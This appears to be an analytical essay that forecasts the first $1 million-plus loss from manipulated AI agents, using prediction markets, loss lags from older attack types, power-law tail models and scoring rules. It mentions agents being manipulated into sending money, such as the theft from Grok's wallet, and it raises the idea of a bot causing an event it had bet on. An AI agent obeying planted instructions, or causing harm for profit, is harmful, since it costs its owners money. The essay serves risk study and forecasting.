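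Manifold's market *Major company suffers serious damage from AI agent in 2026?* covers companies worth over $10 billion. For a yes resolution, the company's own agent must cause a loss above $1 billion, bankruptcy, or a fall of at least half in the company's market value. The agent must not have been deployed to cause harm, and its instructions must not have been meant to be harmful. A payment agent that obeyed a planted instruction would meet the first of these two conditions but perhaps not the second.

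Manifold's market *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* covers more than agent manipulation. It counts each death as $10 million of damage and would include a plane crash or a military strike caused by AI. A manipulated agent that lost $1 billion would probably count too, so the market's price is a rough upper limit on the probability of a manipulation loss that large, but not on the probability of a $1 million loss.

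Two other markets are less relevant. Manifold's *Will a clawdbot have been proven to have exfiltrated without help* (2026) was about whether OpenClaw, a personal agent that people run on their own computers, would send out data without its user's approval. Demonstrations by researchers counted. Manifold's *AI Warning Signs* covers the reverse of agent manipulation, an AI that cheats a person out of at least $500 without being told to.

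| Event | Price | Traders | Date of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent scammed or phished in 2025 | 86% | 33 | 22 July 2025 |
| $100 million from AI loss of control in 2026 | 25% | 26 | 9 May 2026 |
| Large company seriously damaged by its own agent in 2026 | 21% | 7 | 19 April 2026 |
| $1 billion or 100 deaths from one AI incident by end of 2026 | 25% | 71 | 30 October 2025 |
| The same by end of 2030 | 71% | 71 | 30 October 2025 |
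| OpenClaw agent sends out data by end of February 2026 | 67% | 45 | 23 February 2026 |
| AI scams a person unprompted before 2030 | 60% | 9 | 25 July 2025 |

The prices for 2026 are hard to reconcile. Most events that would count as serious damage to a large company would also count as a $100 million loss of control. Prices of 21% and 25% therefore imply that AI damage above $100 million would usually also devastate a very large company. Since losses have a heavy tail, damage that severe should be much rarer than damage above $100 million.

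The likely reason is too little trading. Bets on the large company market totaled 922 units of play money, less than the 1,000 that Manifold offers a new user, so one person with a strong opinion could have set the price.

The market on $1 billion incidents had more traders, but its prices also imply an odd series of yearly hazard rates: 18% in 2026, 27% in 2027, 16% in 2028, 17% in 2029 and 24% in 2030. There is no obvious reason for the risk to jump in 2027, fall and then rise again. The pattern probably comes from small bets on separate years.

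Several comments on the OpenClaw market came from accounts that described themselves as AI agents, and one said it had bet on "yes". A user then asked what would happen if someone told a bot to make money on Manifold and it decided to cause the event itself. This is unlikely to matter with play money and a $1 million threshold, but in a market with real money and a low threshold, a thief could profit from both the theft and the bet.

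Two older Metaculus questions resolved No. *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023) concerned a disaster widely attributed to an AI cyberattack before 2025. The 84 forecasters gave such a disaster about a 1% chance. The second question appears in Manifold's *Will a major cyberattack/malware use LLMs in some important way*, which copied its rules and outcome from Metaculus. Damage of $10 million before 2025 would have been enough for a Yes. In both questions, the attacker uses AI as a tool and the victim need not have an agent. The outcomes are also weak evidence of forecasting skill, because No would have been the most likely result even if the true chance had been 10%.

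At least one Metaculus question covers attacks on AI systems. In about October 2025, forecasters gave an 11% chance that such an attack would cause a significant blackout in the United States before 2028. This is closer to agent manipulation, but the harm is a blackout rather than stolen money.

### Predictions from Gartner and Forrester

The research and advisory firms Gartner and Forrester publish security predictions every year. Most of Gartner's are percentages that few outsiders could check. Intelligent CXO's *By 2028, a quarter of enterprise breaches will be traced back* (2024) reports Gartner's prediction that by 2028, 25% of company breaches would result from outsiders and malicious insiders abusing AI agents. In June 2026, Gartner (2026) gave the same percentage and year but attributed the breaches to poor control over the identities and permissions of software. A breach could fit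 one version and not the other, and testing either would require a reliable count of all breaches and their causes.

In August Gartner predicted that by 2029 more than half of successful attacks on agents would exploit weak access controls and prompt injection. The prediction is about the share of attacks, so it could come true whether losses totaled $10,000 or $10 billion. It appears in a forecast that companies will spend almost $4.8 billion on AI security in 2027. Gartner also used the prediction to advertise a client briefing, *How to Secure AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* (2026).

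A prediction from April is more useful because it includes a starting figure. Gartner expects 15% of companies' generative AI applications to have at least one major security incident a year by 2029, up from 3% in 2025. A fivefold rise would be a good reason to raise a forecast of large losses, but Gartner doesn't say in the announcement how much damage makes an incident major.

Forrester's *Predictions 2026* (2025) forecast that a company's use of AI agents would cause a public breach and lead to dismissals. SecurityBrief's *Forrester forecasts agentic AI breaches & quantum spending surge by 2026* (2025) called this the "first" such breach, which is a stronger claim. The dismissals are hard to check because companies rarely announce why someone lost a job. Forrester was thinking mainly of agents that put speed before accuracy, so the prediction could come true without any attacker.

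The credit data company Experian has warned of something closer to the event in question. Insurance Journal's *Experian* (2026) quotes its warning that attackers could disrupt a victim's agents and "siphon money, goods, or information". The executives behind the warning help companies deal with breaches, and they claim only that this could happen, so no outcome would prove them wrong.

### Who gains from a warning

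People who sell protection benefit from warning about attacks, but security experts with nothing to sell may also lean towards warning, because a false alarm does them little harm while staying silent before a disaster could damage their reputation. Willison admits that some of his own predictions were wrong, which is a good reason to believe he is sincere but not a reason to trust his predictions about timing.

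AI developers have the opposite incentive, to understate the risk, because customers who fear theft will give agents less to do. They also publish many of the test results that others rely on. Jagielski's poll doesn't show this bias. Only one of the nine people from AI companies expected little harm, compared with four of the other 13, and two of the three who named stolen money worked at Google DeepMind. However, the groups are tiny, and people may speak more freely at a conference than in a company announcement.

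The reasons people give are more useful than their conclusions, because a forecaster can check whether the reasons still hold. Zhang expected little damage in 2025 because agents would not have enough access. Agents at the large companies surveyed in May 2026 still lacked that access. If such companies begin to let agents make large payments, Zhang's argument will no longer support a low estimate. Rando's argument will also weaken, because criminals will have more to gain from learning a harder method.

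## From the evidence to a probability over time

A forecaster can estimate when the first large loss will happen from how long older types of attack took to cause one, or from a model of how often thieves steal through agents and how much they take. Those delays mostly put the first large loss between early 2027 and 2031, depending on when the count starts. If there are two thefts a year of more than $50,000 each, the model gives about a 22% chance of a loss of at least $1 million within a year, and about a 5% chance of at least $10 million. The theft rate is an assumption, and limits on what agents can send could reduce the 22% to about 5%.

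### Three starting points for the lag

The table shows how long each older attack type took to cause its first known loss above $1 million. The count can start when someone first describes the attack in public, when someone first uses it against a real victim, or when a single attack could first reach more than $1 million.

| Attack | From first publication | From first known use | From substantial exposure |
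|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | About 6 years | About 5 years | 6 to 7 years |
| Macro viruses (clean-up costs) | Just over 3.5 years | Just over 3.5 years | No clear date |
| Email payment fraud | Loss began before the FBI's first warning | About 3 years | Decades |
| Smart contracts (re-entrancy) | 8 days | None, the first known use was the large loss | Under 3 weeks |
| Synthetic voice or video | Under 3 years, or almost 7 | 10 months, or almost 5 years | Decades |
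| AI agents by December 2026 (no such loss yet) | 4 years | 7 months | At most 19 months |

The first known use of SQL injection, the PacketStorm break-in, was not a theft, so the lag between criminals starting to use the technique and the first large loss may have been shorter than five years. Synthetic voices have two lags because the evidence for the 2020 Hong Kong case is thin. Without that case, the first large loss is Arup's in 2024.

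Prompt injection got its name in 2022. Most of the older attack types caused a large loss within four years. The exceptions are SQL injection and, if the Hong Kong case doesn't count, synthetic voices. These took six to seven years, and the same delay for agents would put the first large loss in 2028 or 2029.

Counting from first criminal use gives a wider range. The clearest theft by manipulation, from Grok's wallet, happened in May 2026. Adding the lags for older attack types to that date gives March 2027 at the earliest and 2031 at the latest. Excluding smart contracts, four attack types had gone seven months from first criminal use without a large loss. At most one of the four had caused a large loss by 19 months, and two or three had by four and a half years. Agent manipulation reaches those ages at the end of 2027 and the end of 2030, so this count gives a base rate of 0% to 25% by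 the end of 2027 and 50% to 75% by the end of 2030.

The start of exposure is the hardest starting point to pin down. Payments through the x402 standard have been measurable since May 2025, but no outsider knows whether a single attack could yet take $1 million. If it couldn't, the period of exposure hasn't begun. Even once it begins, the lags in older cases vary too widely to suggest a date for the first large loss.

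First criminal use is probably the best of the three starting points. It shows that thieves know the method and have found something worth taking, whereas publication may come years before there is any money to steal. But four or five cases are too few to give a precise figure from any starting point.

### Attacks that stayed cheap

Every older attack type in the table led to large losses, so a base rate taken from them is too high. A fairer reference class would also include feared attacks that never caused large losses, such as adversarial images and contactless card skimming.

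An adversarial image is a picture with small changes that make a machine learning system misread it. Researchers described the problem in 2013, and in later experiments, stickers on road signs fooled the kind of software that self-driving cars rely on. Contactless skimming means reading a payment card through someone's pocket or bag. Researchers demonstrated it in 2006, and shops still sell wallets that block it. No loss above $1 million from either attack appears to be publicly documented, although one could have been recorded under another name.

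The reasons are probably commercial. A thief gains nothing when a car misreads a sign. A skimmer has to stand next to each victim, can take only small amounts, and needs a merchant account that the bank can trace. Low limits and traceable payments could also keep losses from agent manipulation small.

Adding such cases lowers the base rate considerably:

| Reference class | Large loss within five years of publication | Base rate |
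|---|---|---|
| The five remembered attack types | 3 or 4 of 5 | 60% to 80% |
| With adversarial images and contactless skimming | 3 or 4 of 7 | 43% to 57% |
| With ten more forgotten attacks (an invented number) | 3 or 4 of 17 | 18% to 24% |

Nobody has a full list of attacks that experts once feared, so the number of forgotten cases is unknown. However, a stranger has already used manipulation to take a six-figure sum from an agent, and many of the forgotten attacks presumably never led to a comparable theft. Forecasters should therefore give the counterexamples less weight than the table does. Counting from first criminal use has a similar effect, because it removes attacks that criminals never adopted from the reference class.

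### How much larger the largest losses are

The lags give a rough date but no loss sizes. A forecaster can estimate sizes from research on other cyber losses, which have a heavy tail. *A Framework for Digital Asset Risks with Insurance Applications* (2024) reports a median loss of $1 million from security incidents involving digital assets, but a mean of $86 million. A few enormous thefts account for the gap. For this reason, *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (2026), which covers 218 incidents and $7.76 billion in losses, advises planning for the tail rather than the mean.

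The usual description of such a tail is a power law. Above some floor m, the chance that a loss exceeds x is:

P(loss > x) = (x/m)^(−α)

The tail exponent α determines how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. If α is 1, losses above $10 million are ten times rarer than losses above $1 million. If α is 0.7, they are only five times rarer, so a smaller α means a heavier tail.

When α is 1 or less, the formula has an infinite mean, so the average of past losses never settles, because sooner or later a new loss is big enough to move it. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, acknowledge that the world's money is finite, but argue that infinite-mean models often fit real losses better.

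This can create the appearance of a trend. Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, show that with an α of 0.7, the total lost grows faster than the time observed, even if attacks stay equally frequent. Doubling the observation period multiplies the typical total by about 2.7, because a longer period has more chances to include a huge case. Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and heavy tails*, found the same problem in yearly data. The security company Symantec reported a 493% rise in stolen records from 2012 to 2013, but correcting the size of one breach reduces the rise to 282%. In simulations without any trend, a rise of 282% occurred in 17.6% of year-to-year comparisons. A reported tripling of losses from agents would therefore be weak evidence that agents had become more dangerous.

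Estimates of α for cyber losses are fairly consistent. Maillart and Sornette studied 956 breaches reported between 2000 and 2008 and measured each by the number of people whose data was lost. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) used insurance claims to find more than 150 events that each hit several organisations, then counted the victims. *Time dynamics of cyber risk* (Eling, Ibragimov and Ning, 2023) measured financial losses, which are closer to what this forecast needs.

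| Research | What it measured | α |
|---|---|---|
| Maillart and Sornette | People affected per breach | 0.7 ± 0.1 |
| Henderson and colleagues | Organisations affected per event | 0.74 |
| Eling and colleagues | Money lost in malicious cyber incidents | 0.70 to 0.97 |
| Chen and Wang (review) | Cyber losses | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| Chen and Wang (review) | Detected fraud in companies | 0.65 |

The tail for money seems to be somewhat lighter than the tail for stolen records because the cost of a breach grows more slowly than the number of records. Edwards and colleagues cite a cost model in which a breach of ten times as many records costs only about 5.7 times as much. Combining that model with an α of 0.7 for records gives an α of about 0.92 for money, which is within the range that Eling and colleagues found. An α of 0.7 may therefore be slightly too pessimistic for agent losses.

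Crypto thefts are a closer comparison, but their exponent is less certain. Elem and Talmon (2026, *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*) found that fewer than 50 of 601 technical exploits account for about 80% of the money lost. They report an exponent of about 1.33 and say it confirms a power law, but their test gives a p-value below 0.001, which normally counts against the fit. Their finding that a few exploits cause most of the losses is still useful, because it doesn't depend on the power law.

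Researchers also disagree about the shape of the tail. Edwards and colleagues found that a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve, best describes breaches of all sizes. They note that its tail is indistinguishable from the power law that Maillart and Sornette found in similar data. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) likewise finds that a log-normal tail and a power law with an upper limit fit equally well.

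The choice of curve makes little difference within the range of past losses but a large difference beyond it. Suppose that a power law with an α of 0.7 and a log-normal curve with a median of $50,000 both give a 12% chance that a theft above $50,000 exceeds $1 million. The chance that it exceeds $10 million is then 2.5% under the power law and 0.6% under the log-normal curve. For $100 million, the chances are 0.5% and 0.01%. A forecast for $1 million is therefore much more reliable than one for $100 million.

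### Estimating the exponent

A common way to estimate α is to plot a histogram of losses on logarithmic scales and draw a straight line through it. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) tested this method on artificial data with a true exponent of 2.5, and the method gave 1.39. The paper recommends maximum likelihood, which gave 2.50. Its exponent describes the density of losses, so it is 1 higher than α as defined above. Anyone borrowing a figure from this literature has to check which exponent it is.

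In terms of α, their formula for n losses x₁ to xₙ above the floor m is:

α = n / [ln(x₁/m) + ln(x₂/m) + … + ln(xₙ/m)]

The standard error, a measure of how far the estimate is likely to be off, is about α/√n.

The record of agent thefts is far too short to estimate the tail exponent α. With a floor of $50,000, it contains only two thefts, the Grok theft of about $174,000 and the disputed second theft from Bankr users, worth $150,000 or $440,000. The lower value gives an α of 0.85 with a standard error of 0.60, and the higher value gives 0.58 with a standard error of 0.41. Either estimate is compatible with almost any tail that researchers have found for other cyber losses. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take about 50 thefts, so a forecaster has to estimate α from older kinds of loss.

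### A model of thefts and sizes

The model combines the number of thefts with their sizes. Let r(t) be the number of thefts a year above the floor m at time t. The expected number of losses above x by time T is:

N = (x/m)^(−α) × ∫₀ᵀ r(t) dt

The integral is the total number of thefts expected by time T, and the factor before it is the share that exceeds x. If thefts happen independently, the chance of at least one loss above x is:

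P = 1 − e^(−N)

Maillart and Sornette offer some support for modeling the number of thefts separately from their sizes. In their data, the frequency of breaches changed greatly between 2000 and 2008, but the distribution of sizes hardly changed. It is also reasonable to assume that large events are independent. Edwards and colleagues found that breaches of at least 500,000 records fit a Poisson distribution, the pattern that independent events produce, while smaller breaches were more clustered.

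Forecasters have used this approach for other rare disasters. Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, fitted a heavy tail to 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007. They estimated an 11% to 35% chance of at least one attack as deadly as September 11 during those years. An attack that large was therefore plausible given the pattern of smaller ones.

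If manipulating agents leads to an average of two thefts a year above $50,000, and α is 0.7, then about one theft in eight exceeds $1 million, because $1 million is 20 times the $50,000 floor and 20^(−0.7) is 0.123. The expected number of losses above $1 million is therefore about 0.25 a year, and the chance of at least one within a year is 22%. The same calculation gives a 5% chance of at least one loss above $10 million within a year, and a 1% chance of one above $100 million.

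If the rate doubles every year, about 20 thefts are expected over three years, most of them in the third. That gives a 92% chance of a $1 million loss and a 39% chance of a $10 million loss over the whole period. If no $1 million loss has happened before a given year starts, the chance of one during that year is 30% in the first year, 51% in the second and 76% in the third.

The model also estimates the size of the first large loss. With an α of 0.7, half of losses above $1 million exceed $2.7 million, one in five exceeds $10 million, and one in 25 exceeds $100 million. The first loss above $1 million will therefore probably be a few million dollars, but there is a real chance it will pass two thresholds at once, as the theft from The DAO did.

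### Changing the assumptions

The table gives the chance of at least one loss within three years. Every row starts from two thefts a year above $50,000.

| α | Yearly change in thefts | $1 million | $10 million | $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Halve | 43% | 16% | 5% |
| 0.5 | None | 74% | 35% | 13% |
| 0.5 | Double | 99% | 76% | 36% |
| 0.7 | Halve | 27% | 6% | 1% |
| 0.7 | None | 52% | 14% | 3% |
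| 0.7 | Double | 92% | 39% | 9% |
| 1.0 | Halve | 12% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1.0 | None | 26% | 3% | 0.3% |
| 1.0 | Double | 64% | 10% | 1% |

Growth and α matter about equally at $1 million, but α matters more at $100 million because the forecast there relies on a part of the tail with no agent thefts.

Doubling every year is a strong assumption. In the catalogue by Wang and colleagues, incidents with an attacker grew at a yearly rate of about 40% between 2025 and 2026. If thefts grew at that rate and α were 0.7, the chance of a loss within three years would be 72% for $1 million and 22% for $10 million. But most of those incidents were researchers' demonstrations, so the number of thefts could be growing faster or slower.

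Studies of other cyber incidents disagree about whether they become larger or more frequent over time. Edwards and colleagues found that breaches in the United States did neither between 2005 and 2015. Eling and colleagues, using later data and correcting for slow reporting, found that the number of malicious incidents had grown exponentially for two decades, while their typical size had not clearly changed. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* finds that hacks did become larger. A constant size distribution is therefore a fair starting assumption, but agent losses could grow if owners raise their agents' limits.

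A forecaster who is unsure about growth should average the final probabilities, not the rates. If doubling and halving are equally likely and α is 0.7, the probabilities are 92% and 27%, which average to about 59%. Averaging the expected numbers of losses first would give 75%, which is too high because losses beyond the first add nothing to the chance that at least one happens.

With a constant rate and an α of 0.7, the model gives a 63% chance of a $1 million loss within four years. The lags for older attack types, counted from first criminal use, gave a 50% to 75% chance by the end of 2030. This agreement is mildly reassuring, but a different assumed rate would have removed it.

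### Where the model breaks

Very little evidence supports the assumed rate. The Grok theft falls below the floor once the returned money is subtracted, and the second Bankr theft may not have involved manipulation. Depending on the rules, the record for 2026 contains zero, one or two thefts. Even a true count of exactly one is compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from 0.03 to 5.6 thefts a year. Across that range alone, the one-year chance of a $1 million loss goes from 0.3% to 50%.

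Slow reporting makes counts of recent incidents too low. Eling and colleagues found that a cyber incident typically went unnoticed for 33 days, but the average was 182 days because some went unnoticed for years. Incidents typically took another 538 days to enter the database they studied, and only about 5% of those in the database had a known financial loss. A December 2026 count of agent thefts will therefore probably rise later, even if no new thefts occur.

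Limits on wallets and accounts cap the size of a theft, even if losses in other settings have a heavy tail. If only one in five of the thefts that the model predicts will exceed $1 million hits an agent able to send that much, the one-year chance of a loss that large falls from 22% to 5%. This adjustment may count some of the effect twice, because the older data already includes victims with little to steal. But no agent is publicly known to control millions of dollars by itself, so some reduction is clearly right.

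Maillart and Sornette found a similar limit in data breaches, where organisations with ten times as many employees had a worst case about 20 times as large. For agents, the relevant size is how much money they can send. As owners raise that amount, the cut-off moves up and the borrowed tail becomes more realistic.

The model treats each theft as a separate event, but one campaign can hit thousands of agents at once. Henderson and colleagues argue that the largest cyber losses will necessarily come from events with many victims. *A stochastic SIR model for cyber contagion* (2026) simulates such an event spreading between insured companies like an infection. In the simulation, the chance that the companies together lose more than €1 million in a day rises from negligible at the start to 60% by day 24. This rise could not be predicted from the sizes of individual thefts.

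A forecaster can add campaigns as a separate source of risk. If 0.05 campaigns a year (an invented figure) are expected to cause losses above $1 million, the total expected number of such losses rises from 0.25 to 0.30 a year, and the chance of at least one within a year rises from 22% to 26%. If wallet limits are strict, campaigns could be the larger source of risk.

Both defenders and thieves react to losses. Henderson and colleagues describe companies switching off their computers as news of the NotPetya attack spread, which limited the damage. Blockchain operators can also sometimes freeze stolen money. Elem and Talmon studied 52 such interventions and found that a small group of key holders typically stopped an attack within about 30 minutes, while a community vote took days or weeks. After thieves took about $220 million from Cetus, a trading platform on the Sui blockchain, the blockchain's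 operators froze $162 million. Such efforts probably concentrate on the largest thefts, which would give net losses a thinner tail than gross losses.

But freezes are not reliable. Sonic Labs froze an attacker's addresses within two hours, yet 78.5% of the money escaped because the attacker had signed permissions that let another address move it. A successful theft can also attract imitators, so the hazard could rise after a loss before defences bring it down. Paddock's *Editorial* (2013) reports that critics of the terrorism estimate questioned whether attacks are independent and come from one unchanging distribution, an objection that also applies here.

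Finally, people who wanted money committed most past thefts. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) analyses a mixture of profit-seekers, who cause limited losses, and attackers who want to damage shared financial systems. If 1% of attacks are destructive and each does more damage than any theft, those attacks make up the entire worst 1% of losses. A tail fitted to past thefts would miss them, and collecting data on more thefts wouldn't help. This matters mainly for losses of $100 million or more, and much of the damage would be consequential losses rather than money that an agent sent away.

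### Updating on a new reading

New evidence should change the part of the model it concerns. News about exposure changes where the tail is cut off. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% probability that agents able to send $1 million are common enough for the 22% estimate to hold, and a 70% probability that they are so rare that the one-year chance is 2%. The overall one-year chance is then 0.3 × 22% + 0.7 × 2%, or about 8%.

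Then a new survey of 60 large companies finds three that let agents pay without a person's approval, up from none in the May 2026 survey. Suppose the forecaster thinks this result had a 60% chance if high-limit agents are common and a 10% chance if they are rare. The result is then six times as likely if they are common, so the odds move from 3:7 to 18:7. The probability that such agents are common rises from 30% to 72%, and the one-year chance of a $1 million loss rises from 8% to about 16%.

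That is a big change for one survey, and it depends on the 60% and 10%. A more cautious forecaster might think that companies that let agents buy office supplies would answer the survey the same way as companies that let them buy factories. If the result is only two times more likely when high-limit agents are common than when they aren't, the one-year chance rises to about 11%.

A new theft changes the estimated rate instead. A forecaster can treat the assumed rate of two a year as if it came from two thefts in one year of observation, then add the new observations:

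new rate = (2 + new thefts) / (1 + new years)

Three more thefts above $50,000 in the next six months would raise the estimated rate of such thefts to 3.3 a year and the one-year chance of a $1 million loss from 22% to 34%. Six months without one would lower the rate to 1.3 a year and the chance to 15%. Both should fall by less if some thefts could have happened but not yet been reported. The size of one new theft should hardly change α, which is estimated from much larger sets of older losses.

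Better results in controlled tests should usually change the estimate least, because owners can keep using older models. If a new model halves the attack success rate, a quarter of the owners of money-handling agents switch to it and nothing else changes, the theft rate falls by an eighth, which lowers the one-year chance from 22% to 19%.

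## How to score these forecasts

Scoring forecasts of the first large loss fairly requires written rules on what counts, which date applies and who decides. Even with good rules, a single outcome is weak evidence of skill. Suppose one forecaster gave a 50% chance of a $1 million loss by the end of 2026 and another gave 22%. Someone who initially considered either forecast equally likely to be the better one should be only about 61% confident in the lower forecast if no such loss occurs by then.

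### A model question

The four tests for a large loss don't settle what evidence is good enough or how to treat awkward cases. This question fills those gaps for 2027:

*Will manipulation of an AI agent cause a net direct loss of more than $1 million in 2027?*

1. The answer is Yes if an outsider manipulates someone else's AI agent through planted text, poisoned memory or persuasion, and the agent then sends away or spends more than $1 million that it would otherwise have kept.
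2. The date of a loss is the day the money moved, in UTC. Thefts by one attacker using one method count as one loss, and its date is the day the total passed $1 million.
3. Crypto tokens count at what they would have sold for when they moved.
4. Money or tokens that return to the victim within 180 days reduce the loss, and returned tokens keep their original value. Insurance payments and compensation do not reduce it.
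5. A loss with several causes counts if it would not have happened without the manipulation. It does not count if the attacker already had access that allowed the same transfer without deceiving the agent.
6. Acceptable evidence is a company filing, a detailed statement by the victim or the agent's operator, a court judgment, a guilty plea or an official finding. A blockchain record can prove the amount, but one of these other sources must confirm the cause.
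7. The evidence must be public by 31 December 2028. Otherwise the answer is No.
8. Three people, whom the organiser names before the question opens, settle disputes by majority vote. They decide what is more likely than not and publish their reasons. None of them may bet on the question or work for a company that sells agents or protection for them.

The rule on recoveries can determine the result. If a bank freezes and returns 58% of a $1.5 million theft, the net loss is $630,000 and the answer is No. Insurance payments don't reduce the net loss, because they only move it from the victim to the insurer. A second question about losses before recoveries would show how much the rule matters.

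The rule on mixed causes will be the hardest to apply. In Manifold's *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?*, the market's creator declined to require that an incident could not have happened without AI, because that would take too much speculation. This worry is reasonable for a crime that someone planned with a chatbot, but less serious for a payment, because the agent's logs usually contain the text it read just before paying. A trader on the same market complained that nothing would ever meet a standard of "directly and unambiguously". A standard of more likely than not avoids that problem, and Manifold uses it in its market on serious damage to a large company.

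A rule on evidence can also be too narrow. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a question about whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. A launch took place, but the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense. The model question therefore accepts several kinds of source. The panel can use news reports to find one of these sources, but a headline is not enough. The creator of Manifold's market on scammed agents suggested resolving it by a reliable news outlet's wording, which would have counted the OpenAI model's spending of worthless test tokens as a robbery.

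Naming the judges in advance prevents arguments about who should settle a dispute. Rethink Priorities also describes a 2016 bet on whether restaurants would regularly sell meat grown from animal cells. Near the end of 2021, it was unclear what "restaurant" and "regularly sell" meant, and the bet needed an arbiter. Metaculus normally leaves such decisions to its administrators but appoints a "resolution council" for its most important questions. It resolves a question as ambiguous when nobody can establish what happened, and annuls it when the facts are clear but the question's wording doesn't cover them.

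Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* discourage questions that could reward someone for a harmful act, with exceptions for matters of clear public interest. A question about theft probably qualifies for an exception, but it should not carry a large cash prize.

### The date of the loss and the date of the news

Google lost money to email fraud in 2013, but the loss stayed hidden for years. A forecast of a large email fraud "by the end of 2014" was therefore right if the date of the transfer counts, but wrong if the public had to know by then. For questions about when something will happen, Metaculus uses the date the event met the criteria, even if the evidence arrives later.

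The model question does the same but stops waiting at the end of 2028. Its answer therefore depends on two things:

P(Yes) = P(loss in 2027) × P(public in time, given a loss)

A forecaster who sees a 22% chance of a loss, and a 60% chance (an invented figure) that it would become public in time, should answer 13% rather than 22%, because a loss counts only if it becomes public in time.

Waiting longer catches more losses that are reported late, but it delays the score. Under the model question, a theft in January 2027 has almost two years to become public, while one in December has only one year. The organiser can publish a provisional score in early 2028 and correct it at the deadline. Metaculus allows such corrections, and some of its questions provide for them from the start.

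People who need an answer sooner can ask whether a qualifying loss will become public during 2027, regardless of when it happened. If a company admits in 2027 that its agent paid a thief $3 million in 2026, this question resolves Yes, but the payment doesn't count toward a question about losses that happen in 2027.

### Incident databases as judges

A public database built from news coverage can miss some qualifying losses and include others that don't qualify. Public databases still seem convenient for scoring forecasts, and Manifold's market on a $100 million loss of control lists official incident databases among its sources.

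According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service groups articles about the same event. OpenAI's language models then classify the event as an incident, a hazard or neither, and another model summarizes it from up to three of the articles. The OECD doesn't independently verify the information. The monitor collects articles about an event for only four days, and later articles are likely to appear as a separate event. So a correction or court ruling a year later may never appear in the original entry.

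In the OECD's mistaken entry on websites with hidden payment instructions, the model-generated label described the harm as "realized, not just potential", although Zscaler had identified no victim.

A single false entry can cause a question about a first loss to be resolved incorrectly. Suppose a database has 200 entries on agents and money, and each has an independent 1% chance of wrongly reporting a loss above $1 million. The chance of at least one such error is 87%, so if no large loss had occurred, a rule that accepted any entry as proof would probably give the wrong answer.

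Some losses may never make the news because the company settles quietly. Coverage also changes for reasons unrelated to harm. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* finds that media attention shifts between subjects such as synthetic media, child safety and cyberattacks. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026) reports that the number of incidents in the OECD's data is rising, but not as a share of all AI-related events in the news. A growing count may therefore mean only that journalists are writing more about AI.

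Incident databases will probably automate more of their classification. The AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI incident classification* describes a tool that uses language models to help classify entries, because the number of reports could grow dramatically. Automation makes databases more useful for finding cases, but the judges should still read the original evidence, particularly since 30% of the records that Wang and colleagues checked needed correction.

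### Two scores for a yes-or-no question

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for Yes and 0 for No:

Brier score = (p − outcome)²

The logarithmic score uses only the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

log score = −ln(probability of the actual outcome)

Lower is better for both, although some sites, including Metaculus, reverse the sign of the log score.

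Both are proper scoring rules, so forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. A simpler formula can lack this property. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of awarding points equal to the probability of the actual outcome. Someone who honestly gives a 17% chance of rolling a six would average 0.72 points, while someone who claims 5% would average 0.80. The Brier score removes the reward for exaggeration. If the true probability is p and the forecaster states q, the expected score is:

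(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first part is the penalty for misjudging the probability, and it is zero only when q equals p. The second part comes from chance, and no forecaster can avoid it.

Suppose forecaster A gives a 20% chance of a $1 million loss by the end of 2025 and a 50% chance by the end of 2026. Forecaster B gives 5% and 22%. If no such loss happens by the end of 2026, A's mean Brier score is (0.20² + 0.50²)/2, or 0.145, and B's is (0.05² + 0.22²)/2, or about 0.025. If the loss comes in mid-2026, the scores for the 2025 forecasts don't change, but B's 2026 forecast scores (0.22 − 1)², or about 0.608.

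| Mean score | No loss by the end of 2026 | Loss in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A, Brier | 0.145 | 0.145 |
| B, Brier | 0.025 | 0.305 |
| A, logarithmic | 0.458 | 0.458 |
| B, logarithmic | 0.150 | 0.783 |

A's scores don't change because 50% is equally far from both outcomes. With a few weeks of 2026 left and no verified loss, B is ahead.

The Brier and log scores differ most when an unlikely event happens. If a $100 million loss happens, a forecaster who gave it 1% gets a Brier score of 0.980, and one who gave it 0.1% gets 0.998. Their log scores are 4.6 and 6.9. The log score therefore better separates forecasts about the far tail, where the power law and the log-normal curve differ most. But one surprise, or one mistaken resolution, can dominate a forecaster's average log score. Metaculus limits this effect by accepting only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9%.

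If people can update their forecasts during the year, the scoring also needs to stop them from gaining an advantage by starting near 100% and lowering the number towards December. This tactic could work because a question about a first loss can end early only with a Yes. Metaculus prevents it by averaging the score over the whole planned period and scoring each day after an early Yes as zero.

### Scoring a whole distribution of dates

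A forecast over time gives a probability F(s) that the loss has happened by each date s. Every date is then a separate yes-or-no question with its own Brier score. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, adds up these scores over time:

CRPS = ∫ (F(s) − H(s))² ds

H(s) is 0 before the loss and 1 from the day it happens. Until then, the score penalizes any probability forecasters gave to the loss having already happened, and afterwards it penalizes any probability they gave to it not having happened yet. The score is in units of time.

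If the loss has not happened by the scoring date, its timing is right-censored, meaning we know only that it will come later, if at all. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, recommend stopping the integral at the scoring date, so that the score covers only the observed period.

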